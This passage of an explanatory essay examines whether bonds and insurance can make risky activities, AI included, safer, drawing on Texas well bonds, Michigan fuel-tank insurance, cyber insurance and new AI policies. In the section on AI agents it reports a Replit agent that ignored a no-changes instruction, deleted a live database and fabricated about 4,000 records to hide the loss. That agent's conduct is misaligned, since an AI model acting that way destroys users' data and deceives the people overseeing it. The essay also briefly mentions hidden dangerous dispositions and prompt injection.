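|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
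| Second fifth | 8.4% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 6.7% | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

In his main estimates, Boomhower attributes five to seven percentage points of the 2002 exits to the bond. As a check, he compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which any national shock to the industry would also have affected, and got 7.5 points. He found no effect among the largest firms.

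In 2002 the smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases to other operators, compared with 9.0% in the years on either side. For their best leases the figure rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The transfers clustered around the licence renewal date, as expected if firms were selling to avoid the bond. Small firms that posted bonds also cut output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, but some high-cost wells stopped producing altogether. Boomhower suggests that these wells may have been doing more harm than good. Running such wells is the second error that Shavell described.

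### Fewer orphan wells and fewer violations

Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Orphaned wells per lease fell from about 0.08 to 0.025, and nearly all of the improvement came from small firms. The later figures cover firms that had posted a bond and then left. A company that quit in 2002 because it couldn't get a bond could still abandon its wells, although many evidently found buyers for them.

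Violations of groundwater protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. These results are less secure than the ones on exit. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he can't show that small, newly bonded firms had fewer of them. For both measures he compared the periods before and after June 2001, when the law passed, so another change at about that time might explain the declines. He did check every other rule that the commission introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002, and found mostly procedural changes.

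June 2001 was also nine months before anyone needed a bond. An early improvement would still make sense, because sureties look at a driller's past conduct, which gave small firms good reason to improve their records before applying. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, attributes the fall in violations partly to better practice and partly to the departure of the firms with the worst records. Trout cites the study as evidence that compulsory cover can improve outcomes where firms are judgment-proof.

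The results are striking because the bonds were so small. An operator with 100 or more wells has to post $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, whereas plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. If a company had 100 wells that cost $30,000 each to plug, the bond would cover a twelfth of the $3m it owed, so it could still gain by walking away. Much of the bond's effect probably came from making small firms find someone willing to vouch for them, because firms that couldn't do so had to leave the market.

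Low bonds leave most of the bill unfunded. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* put the cost of plugging and cleaning up wells at $151.3bn on the states' own figures, if the work falls to government. Higher bonds would cover more of the bill, but a surety has to investigate each customer, and for a small operator the investigation and paperwork can cost more than the expected plugging bill. Requiring higher bonds may therefore drive out sound small firms along with reckless ones.

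An operator can also delay having to plug a well by keeping it officially active. According to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026), a Texas well counts as active if it produces at least one barrel a month for a year, or five barrels a month for three months. Landowners and campaigners complain that companies avoid plugging wells by keeping them barely running, or by reporting that they are. A surety owes nothing while the well is officially active.

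### Michigan's fuel tanks

Most underground fuel tanks belong to petrol stations. Until about 1990 nearly all these tanks were bare steel, which rusts, and a leak could cost more to clean up than a small station would ever earn. In 1988 the federal government began requiring owners to show that they had at least $1m per incident to pay for leaks. Station owners protested that they could not find affordable insurance, so many states set up public funds to provide the cover.

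Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, neighbouring states with almost identical funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and a petrol tax covered the rest. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

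Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 1997, cover for a new three-tank system of reinforced fibreglass cost between $825 and $1,350 a year, depending on the insurer. For bare steel tanks installed in 1975, two insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610, and a third refused to insure them. The insurers knew how steel corrodes, so they could set premiums by a tank's age, material and construction without waiting for it to leak.

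These differences were large enough that they could affect an owner's decision. At one insurer's prices, replacing three 25-year-old tanks this year instead of next would save about $3,300 in premiums. Yin and colleagues put the cost of replacing them a year early at roughly $2,700, so the owner would gain by acting now. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the difference between a good and a bad rating was worth less than a day's revenue.

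An average of 6.51 in every 100 Michigan facilities had a leak each year between 1990 and 1994, compared with 2.56 between 1996 and 2003. Leaks fell in Illinois too, from 5.23 to 2.82, as federal rules forced owners everywhere to replace or upgrade old tanks. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. That comes to about 400 fewer leaks a year and more than 3,000 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided spending about $400m.

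About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. They cut their number of tanks by 16%, while stations in Illinois kept about as many as before. The number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level at the Michigan stations and rose by 31% at those in Illinois. The other half came from closures. Michigan's leakiest stations closed sooner, although no more stations closed there than in Illinois. A premium of a few thousand dollars was too small to ruin a typical station, but it could be enough to close a marginal one with old tanks. In Texas, where a fifth of the firms earned less than $27,000 a year, a new expense was much more likely to put a firm out of business.

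Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks than Illinois, so it had more room to improve, and some of its extra fall in leaks might have happened anyway. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for other changes in Michigan during the same years, which can't be ruled out because only one state made the switch. Installation dates were missing for 53% of tanks in Illinois, though this affects the figures for active stations and tank ages more than the total number of leaks.

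Owners might also have reported fewer of their leaks, because one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a claim. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because inspectors visited more than 30% of Michigan's facilities each year, the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day, and buyers routinely test the soil before they purchase a station. They still wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds. By contrast, findings on pollution liability insurance in China, including those of Chen and colleagues (2022) and Shi and colleagues (2023), are mixed.

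It would have been hard to get the same result from small owners with fines and direct orders. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that small firms escape fines by declaring bankruptcy and ignore orders to manage their risks better. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency described a similar weakness in the public funds. They were supposed to refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules, but often paid because otherwise the pollution would have stayed in the ground.

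### How large must a bond be when failure is rare?

Tanks leak often, and many wells run dry. A bond against a rare event has to be much larger relative to what the firm gains by taking the risk. In the earlier example, the developer needed at least $222m at stake before it would give up model B's extra $2m a year and choose the safer model A. Suppose the disaster were ten times rarer for both models and ten times more costly. The expected harm would be the same, but the developer would need $2.2bn at stake. At a 5% cost of capital, a cash bond of that size would cost the developer $111m a year to prevent a choice that earns it an extra $2m a year.

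Investors face a similar problem with fund managers. A manager can make steady profits for years by taking bets that nearly always pay a little and occasionally lose everything, and until the loss comes, the results look like skill. Foster and Young argued in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007) that it is extremely difficult to pay good managers without also rewarding these imitators, unless investors know what strategies the managers use. In a later version of the work, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), they showed that no pay scheme based solely on past returns can separate the skilled from the unskilled.

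Suppose a skilled manager runs a $100m fund and beats safe government bonds by 10% every year. She keeps a fifth of the extra profit, which is $2m in the first year. An unskilled manager can try to match her with a bet that gains 10% over bonds with probability 1/1.10, or about 91%, and otherwise loses the whole fund. On average the bet earns no more than bonds, but if he repeats it every year, he has a 62% chance (1/1.10⁵) of matching her record for five years. In general, a manager without skill can copy any record that multiplies the clients' money by *M*, relative to the safe investment, with probability 1/*M*.

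Paying the managers only at the end of the five years doesn't solve the problem, because the imitator still has a 62% chance of collecting as much as the manager he imitates. A clawback, which makes a manager return earlier fees after a loss, does no better over the same period. It takes back fees the imitator had no skill to earn, which leaves him no worse off than if he had never entered the business.

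A posted penalty puts the imitator's own money at risk. In a single year he has a 91% chance of earning $2m and a 9% chance of forfeiting the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $20m to deter him. The money must also stay somewhere safe outside the fund, because if he could invest it there, it would be part of the same fair bet and he would expect to lose nothing on it.

But the skilled manager has to post the $20m too. If she could invest that money using her skill, it would earn 10 percentage points more a year than it does in safe bonds. The $2m a year she gives up equals her fee for managing the fund. A penalty just large enough to deter the imitator therefore leaves her no financial reason to accept the job, and any larger penalty drives her out. Foster and Young found that imitators can still capture a substantial share of the fees even when a scheme includes delayed pay, clawbacks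 or penalties.

The result depends on investors judging managers by their returns alone. Foster and Young's remedy is to let investors see managers' positions and strategies. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, studied managers who have some skill but may neglect it for hidden bets that temporarily make them look better. In their model, such bets are more likely when managers are impatient and can apply their skills to large sums. They propose long contracts in which payment dates shift with the manager's cumulative results, which is more flexible than holding back every bonus for five years.

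An AI developer that sells a system with a hidden dangerous disposition is in much the same position as the imitator. Each year without a failure brings in revenue and improves its reputation. Holding back part of its income would reduce this advantage only if the failure were likely to come before the money was released. With a 1% chance of failure each year, the developer would collect a payment delayed by five years 95% of the time. But a safe developer may have excellent uses for the cash that a bond ties up, particularly if it is young and growing fast. Foster and Young's theorem is about investment returns, and the exact match between the bond's cost and the manager's fee need not hold for software. The theorem is still a reason to expect little from a bond whose price depends only on a clean record.

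### Small AI developers and open-weight models

Many small AI developers are judgment-proof, as many of the Texas drillers were. A compulsory bond would require each small developer to find a guarantor before releasing a model. The Texas evidence suggests that even a modest requirement could drive many of the weakest firms out of the market, and that those with something valuable would sell it to a larger company.

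In Texas, moving work to larger companies was an improvement because they had better environmental records. Nobody has shown that larger AI developers build safer models, so a rule that moved work to them could reduce competition without reducing danger. Surety companies could make this worse by selecting for wealth if they found it easier to read a developer's accounts than to judge its models. The fuel tank insurers did better because they could see what a tank was made of.

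A developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. These developers include companies, universities and volunteers, and many earn nothing from the model with which to pay an insurance premium. Like an abandoned well, a published model can go on doing damage after its owner has disappeared. But a state can use a driller's bond to plug the well, whereas money cannot recall copies of a model from thousands of computers. A bond on a model could only compensate victims or, if the developer knew its price beforehand, discourage the release.

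The surety would also have to decide how long its promise lasts. If it ended after two years, the publisher would face no charge for harm in the third. If it never ended, the surety would be covering harm from every future use of the model, including uses by people who had altered it. A court might then struggle to decide whether the harm came from the original weights or from the changes. By contrast, an inspector can usually trace fuel from a leaking tank to one station, and an insurer can estimate the clean-up bill.

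The greatest difference between fuel tanks and AI is the number of failures. Michigan alone had well over a thousand leaks a year in the early 1990s, enough to show that old steel tanks were worse than new fibreglass ones. If a hundred small AI developers each ran a 1% yearly risk of disaster, there would be one disaster a year on average, and about one year in three would have none. An insurer would need decades of records to tell developers with a 1% risk from those with a 0.5% risk, and by then the models it had rated would be long out of use.

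Bonds may therefore suit smaller, more frequent AI harms better than catastrophes. A developer that deploys a customer service agent could post a bond to cover wrongful refunds or leaked personal data, since these harms are frequent enough to count and the losses are small enough to cover. To cover a rare disaster, a surety would have to examine the model and how its developer trained it.

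## Cyber insurance: a market that priced losses but did little for security

Cyber insurance, which pays for data breaches, ransomware and similar losses, is a closer precedent for AI than fuel tanks or reactors. Steel tanks rust in much the same way everywhere, but a company's computer network changes from month to month, and attackers change their methods once a defence starts to work. Insurers have sold cyber insurance for about twenty years and have usually made money. It is much less clear that their customers became harder to attack, and scholars draw opposite lessons from the record.

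### From silent coverage to separate policies

Older business policies neither mentioned nor priced computer attacks. A company might still claim under its general liability policy if it lost customers' data, or under its property policy if its machines stopped working. This silent coverage cost insurers little as long as most breaches stayed secret.

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about thefts of their personal information. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance market to this law and later ones like it. People who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began selling policies that paid the legal costs. According to a 2015 study cited in the paper, a breached company spent an average of $1.07m on legal costs and only $170,000 on notifying people.

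Older policies still didn't mention cyber losses, so insurers kept covering some of these losses without charging for them. In 2014 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued an exclusion for data breaches in general liability policies. From 2020 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurance, required its insurers to state in property policies whether they covered cyber losses. Exclusions like these pushed customers towards separate cyber policies, which by then also covered ransomware and regulatory investigations. Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from business policies in a similar way.

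A separate policy at least puts a price on the risk. Under silent coverage, a company pays the same premium however good or bad its security is, because the insurer has never considered it.

### Questionnaires and outside scans

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to grow the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then offer discounts to customers who adopted them. Insurers could also revise their demands at each annual renewal, whereas a new regulation might take many years. In a memo, the think tank FDD (2025) still expects premium discounts and competition between insurers to improve security.

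In practice, insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have left it off on a few old accounts, any one of which could let an attacker in. Because insurers learned so little from the answers, most set premiums mainly by revenue and industry.

Insurers also learned less from claims than the government had hoped. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that the law did not require companies to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data. Even when a customer made a claim, lawyers supplied by its insurer sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use the record in court. Trout (2026), their main opponent, agrees on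 this point in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, and writes that some of these lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been attacked.

An insurer could send engineers to examine each network, but it would have to pay them, and customers dislike the intrusion. Brokers, who arrange many of the sales, press insurers to keep assessments light. If one insurer requires an expensive security upgrade and a competitor doesn't, the customer can switch. Even if the customer stays and upgrades, it may move to another insurer the following year, which would then get some of the benefit. According to Trout and colleagues, these pressures are strongest in a soft market, when insurers compete hard for customers and underwriters have little power to insist on better security.

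Over the past decade insurers have added outside scans, in which software checks a customer's internet-facing systems for weaknesses in a few minutes. They can repeat the scan during the year and warn the customer about new problems. Some also get information on security settings from the cloud companies that host their customers' systems. This has made it profitable to insure smaller firms, though large companies with complicated networks still need a closer examination. An outside scan can't show whether a company's backups work or whether its staff would notice an intruder.

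### The ransomware surge

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers had not expected the increase. Insurers usually measure their results by the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. Trout puts the normal target at 40% to 60%. In figures collected by American state insurance regulators, the cyber loss ratio was 32.4% in 2017 and roughly two-thirds in both 2020 and 2021.

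Insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers. They also became stricter about security and eventually agreed on a few minimum requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for intruders. Loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels.

Schwarcz and Wolff treat the episode as proof of how little insurers understood ransomware. Trout attributes the excess losses to the COVID-19 pandemic and counts them as a failure to foresee a pandemic. That can't be the whole explanation if claims were already climbing in 2019. Either way, insurers raised prices and tightened requirements after the losses, too late to influence the precautions companies had taken. Trout and colleagues argue that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, should have insisted on minimum requirements during the soft market. Multi-factor authentication might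 then have spread much earlier and reduced the surge.

Insurers probably sped up the adoption of multi-factor authentication, and Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making it standard. But regulators and software companies were promoting it at the same time, and nobody has separated the effects of the three groups.

Insurance may also have encouraged the attackers. *The Dark Side of Insurance* describes a cycle in which insurers pay ransoms, the money finances more sophisticated attacks, and the attacks increase demand for insurance. Insurance could therefore better protect each customer against ruin while the number of attacks rose. Fuel tank insurance doesn't have this problem, because coverage makes a leak more likely only if the owner becomes careless.

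### How finely do insurers price security?

Schwarcz and Wolff write that most companies pay the same premium whatever they do about security. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because even a 25% discount saves a company little when the premium is small.

If $10m of cyber cover costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, or $5,000 to $50,000 a year, the full discount is worth $1,250 to $12,500. That might persuade a small firm to switch on multi-factor authentication everywhere, but it would not pay for one security engineer. Trout's rough estimate for all American property and liability insurance assumes that premiums average 2% to 3% of the cover. Even at 3%, the discount on $10m of cover would be only $75,000.

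A tenfold range of prices across a market is also weak evidence that insurers price security precisely. In the opening example, the break-even premiums for models A and B were 0.1% and 1% of a $500m limit, and the whole difference came from the danger of the model. But if cyber insurers price by revenue and industry, a large hospital might pay ten times as much as a small design studio, while two similar hospitals with very different security pay nearly the same. Comparing quotes for customers that differ only in their precautions, like the quotes for old and new fuel tanks in Michigan, would better show how finely insurers price security.

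Trout and colleagues offer evidence that some insurers do reduce losses. The quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently do more than 20% better than the market. Their lead over the worst quarter widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware tested insurers' methods. Some leading specialists that combine insurance with security services report similarly low loss ratios.

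The gap in insurers' loss ratios is weaker evidence of better security than it appears. Ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the top and the bottom, even if the difference is luck, and a bad year will tend to widen it. An insurer can also get a low loss ratio by charging more or turning away risky applicants, neither of which makes any customer safer. Trout and colleagues think accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences. They may be right, but the figures don't show how much is due to better security.

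Their second piece of evidence is a survey of German businesses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured firms and by about 250% across the whole economy. This comparison is more relevant than the loss ratios because it concerns the customers' losses. But firms that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful to begin with, or may have improved faster for other reasons. Neither the loss ratios nor the German survey provides a before-and-after comparison like the one in Michigan.

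### NotPetya, Merck and attacks by states

In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the total cost at roughly $10bn and the insured part at $3bn.

These losses were correlated because one piece of software harmed many policyholders at once. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by selling policies in different regions, but companies in every region use the same few operating systems and cloud services.

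Merck, an American drug company, claimed about $1.4bn under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, citing a standard exclusion for hostile or warlike acts by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It held that a reasonable customer would understand the exclusion to mean armed conflict, and noted that the insurers had not changed the old wording although they knew that states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court upheld the result in 2023, and Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

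The cyber loss ratio was low in 2017 partly because silent coverage had shifted much of the loss from NotPetya to other types of insurance. Merck's claim alone was equal to almost half of the $3bn, and it fell on property insurers. Trout cites the low ratio as evidence that insurers had successfully priced in attacks like NotPetya, but his other example is better evidence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide and cost insurers between $400m and $1.5bn, and early reports suggest that it did not cause large increases in premiums.

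In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to limit their cover for state attacks. Standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The policies also had to set out how the insurer and the customer would decide whether a state was responsible. Insurers could still cover smaller state attacks, but not the ones most likely to hit many customers at once.

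Insurers have good reason to fear such an event. Trout reports a 2023 estimate that a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe in the United States would cause $30bn in insured losses. Cyber insurers collect only about $16bn a year in premiums worldwide and pass half of that to reinsurers. They also leave most ordinary losses with their customers. In an average breach, cyber insurance pays only 28% of an insured business's loss.

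Cyber insurance is profitable partly because insurers have been careful about what they cover. Excluding a risk protects the insurer, but it also means that premiums don't include a charge for that risk. So a company doesn't get a lower premium for choosing the software supplier less likely to spread an attack like NotPetya.

### Schwarcz and Wolff on AI

Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, expect AI insurance to follow the same course. If legislators make AI companies liable for more harm, the companies will buy insurance, and the effect of the liability will depend on how insurers set premiums and what they require of policyholders. They think insurers will again base premiums on a company's size and industry, so a company that spends heavily on safety will pay about the same as one that doesn't.

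They give several reasons. Companies can legally leave many AI incidents unreported, and the victim of a computer attack may never learn that AI wrote the malicious code. Insurers lack the staff to examine AI systems, and customers will resist long inspections. There is also less agreement about which AI safeguards work than about passwords and encryption. Finally, most businesses rely on a few companies' models, so a fault in one could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. That gives insurers a reason to exclude such faults or limit how much cover they sell.

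They also warn that AI insurers might use lawyers to keep findings out of court, as cyber insurers do, or require safeguards that impress a judge but have little effect on the system.

Some of Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence could support the other side. They cite a 2025 IBM study to show how hard AI is to secure. In that study, 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. But access controls are a basic precaution that an insurer could ask for on a form. Insurers that did only this might still prevent many ordinary breaches, though they would learn nothing about how a model behaves in an emergency.

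Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for some AI risks. Crashes of self-driving cars are visible and could become frequent enough for insurers to build good statistical models. For most other risks, they prefer regulation that requires companies to report harms, test their systems and undergo audits. Insurers failed for two decades to collect good data on cyberattacks before Congress passed a reporting law in 2022, and Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to start sooner with AI. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. The history of cyber insurance supports their case for mandatory reporting. It doesn't show that only regulation can work, because it includes no comparable period in which regulators tried to do what insurers had failed to do.

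### Can insurers act as regulators?

The disagreement is older than AI insurance. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do some of a regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. In a condensed version of their article published by the Cato Institute, they reason that good rules require information about how people behave and which precautions are worth their cost. Officials, they say, are not usually better informed than others and are not paid by results, whereas an insurer that judges a risk badly loses money or customers. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways insurers can influence behaviour, including how they handle claims and deal with public regulators.

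Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz replied to this line of thought in 2022. They accept that insurers take steps against moral hazard, but deny that this usually makes customers safer than they would be without insurance. Suppose a company would spend $1m a year on security if it were uninsured. Insurance alone would cut that to $400,000, and the insurer's requirements would then raise it to $800,000. The requirements would add $400,000 of precautions, but the company would still spend $200,000 less than it would uninsured. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control. They also describe insurers that underprice risks to win market share or fail to cooperate with one another.

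Most of the cyber evidence doesn't meet their test, because it shows what insurers demanded and how profitable they were, not what the same companies would have done without insurance. The evidence does undermine Ben-Shahar and Logue's assumption that competition would reward the insurer with the best information. In cyber insurance, competition also hurt insurers that asked customers for too much information.

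### Trout's reply

Trout accepts much of this criticism of cyber insurance but thinks insurers could still make frontier AI safer. An insurer that can't price a precaution can refuse to cover anyone who hasn't taken it, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer might require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Insurers can also pay experts to attack a model and see how it fails, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. A government agency would also lack data and expertise.

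He also sees value in crude prices. If a premium rises with a company's size and the scale of its deployment, the company pays something now for possible future harm and may expand more slowly. This could curb the second error Shavell describes, doing too much of a dangerous activity, but it gives a developer no reason to choose model A over model B if both would be sold on the same scale.

Trout disagrees most strongly with Schwarcz and Wolff about catastrophes. An insurer with thousands of small cyber customers can absorb many mistakes and raise its prices the next year, but an insurer covering a few AI developers for enormous losses can't. The single pool or mutual he proposes for those developers would also remove the competition that weakened cyber insurers' demands, because developers couldn't switch to an insurer with a shorter questionnaire. A mutual could also draw on its members'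 experts. Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the subsidiary would be too dependent on the parent to restrain it.

Cyber insurers have mostly excluded catastrophic risks or set low limits on cover for them, so this depends on someone making insurers offer the cover or persuading AI developers to form a mutual insurer. Trout agrees that this is unlikely to happen without intervention. A mutual would also be difficult because each developer would have to show its models and safety methods to a body owned by its competitors.

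Trout reviewed past catastrophes and found that insurers price dangers they have recognised reasonably well, even with little data, but fail badly with dangers they never considered. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while property and cyber insurers had overlooked their exposure and lost heavily. A specialised AI insurer would likewise have no basis for pricing a danger its experts had never imagined.

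## Insurance and performance warranties for AI agents

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI, while many others have started to exclude AI from their coverage. Much of the demand comes from businesses that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or placing orders with little human supervision. An agent's mistakes can be expensive. Trout and colleagues describe how an agent made by the software company Replit ignored an instruction to make no changes, deleted a live database, and invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss.

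### The exclusion forms of January 2026

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insurance for AI losses is still silent coverage, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Since January 2026, American insurers that want to end silent coverage have been able to use three optional forms from the Insurance Services Office. Big I's guide for insurance agents, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, describes what each form excludes.

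| Form | Insurance it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition, which the office also uses in CG 40 48, covers both a chatbot that drafts advertisements and an agent that moves money.

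The phrase "arising out of" may also exclude more claims than customers expect. According to an article in the National Law Review, the insurer doesn't necessarily have to show that AI was the only cause of a loss. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives builders a similar warning about CG 40 47. Suppose a site manager asks a chatbot for a lifting plan, the crane crew follows only half of it, and the load falls on a passer-by. The builder's insurer could argue that the claim arose out of generative AI, though a court might disagree.

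The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It bars claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, including cases where a customer fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

It isn't yet clear how many policies will contain these exclusions. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG and Chubb have the option to use them. American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers have filed. But Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise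 clients to look for cover elsewhere.

An exclusion leaves the loss with the business that uses AI. This removes moral hazard, so a business with enough assets has a reason to look for a safer model. But the exclusion applies equally to every generative model, so the insurer doesn't reward the business for choosing a safer one, and the business has to judge the difference from its own short experience. Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them, some insurers might refuse to cover the business at all.

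### What a business can buy instead

The German reinsurer Munich Re sold its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud-detection model. Its current product page, *aiSure™*, lists three kinds of cover: what a seller owes under a performance guarantee, what a user loses through its own model's mistakes, and legal claims over matters such as discrimination or copyright. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the limit is up to $50m.

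Some of this cover pays even if nobody sues. If a seller guarantees that its model will catch fraudulent payments, Munich Re can reimburse the customer for the ones it misses. In an example from Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reported that the insurer Mosaic began selling a related product in February 2026, with a limit of €15m, US$15m or C$15m. Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that the policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target, which varies by model and depends on the seller's guarantee.

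To set the premium, Munich Re examines how the developer built and monitors the model, then uses past performance data to estimate how likely it is to fall short. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the premium depends on the model's quality and stability. The price of covering ordinary errors therefore differs between better and worse models. This is possible because a fraud-detection model makes so many decisions that its mistakes soon show up in the data. Munich Re describes the product as "suited to covering high frequency, low severity events". Past performance data would not reveal a dangerous disposition that no situation had yet triggered.

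The startup Armilla began with warranties, offering in 2023 to refund a buyer's licence fee if a model it had assessed missed its targets. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) gives the terms of a later version. The premium was 3% to 5% of the model subscription, and the assessment cost $10,000 to $20,000. A buyer could recover at most the annual cost of the model. For a subscription of $200,000 a year, the annual premium would be $6,000 to $10,000. If the model caused $5m of damage, the buyer would still bear $4.8m.

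Under the sample terms, the warranty doesn't apply after a cyberattack or an adversarial attack, if the vendor changes the model in a way that alters its performance, or if the buyer's data are incomplete or misleading compared with the data in the assessment. These exclusions also matter for rare failures, because a hidden disposition may well appear in these circumstances, which the assessment didn't include.

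The premium suggests that Armilla had much more common failures in mind. If every claim returned the full fee, a premium of 3% to 5% would break even at a failure rate of 3% to 5% a year. That is 30 to 50 times model A's disaster rate in the opening example. Armilla's *AI Insurance* page still advertises a performance warranty, backed by Swiss Re, Chaucer and Greenlight Re.

Since April 2025 Armilla has also sold liability insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's. In January Armilla (2026) announced a higher limit of $25m per company, but its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* page gives a limit of $5m for any one model, so a company that relies on a single model has at most $5m of cover. The policy pays for other people's losses from false outputs, agents' wrong decisions, leaks of private data and damage to property. In one of Armilla's examples, a procurement agent falls below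 an agreed level of order accuracy and orders from the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers the clients' extra costs.

According to Newsmax, Armilla tests models before it covers them and avoids medical diagnosis and mental health. Its chief executive said that it could estimate a model's probability of failing without years of past claims (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*).

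The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, according to a guide from the speech software company ElevenLabs, and certified companies must pass performance tests every quarter. ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its voice agents after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The test designers draw on documented failures, such as prompt injection and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

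Another newcomer, Testudo, planned to insure AI-using businesses without requiring what Big I calls "invasive, time-consuming audits". If customers prefer its lighter process, competition may lead other insurers to relax their requirements, as it did in cyber insurance.

### What AI vendors promise in their contracts

Under standard contracts, an uninsured business can recover little of its loss from the company that supplied the model. In business terms published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to indemnify customers against claims that their services infringed someone's intellectual property, which means defending the customer and paying the damages. Both companies capped most of their other liability at about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic supplied its outputs "as is", and OpenAI's main warranty was that its services would match their documentation.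 Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

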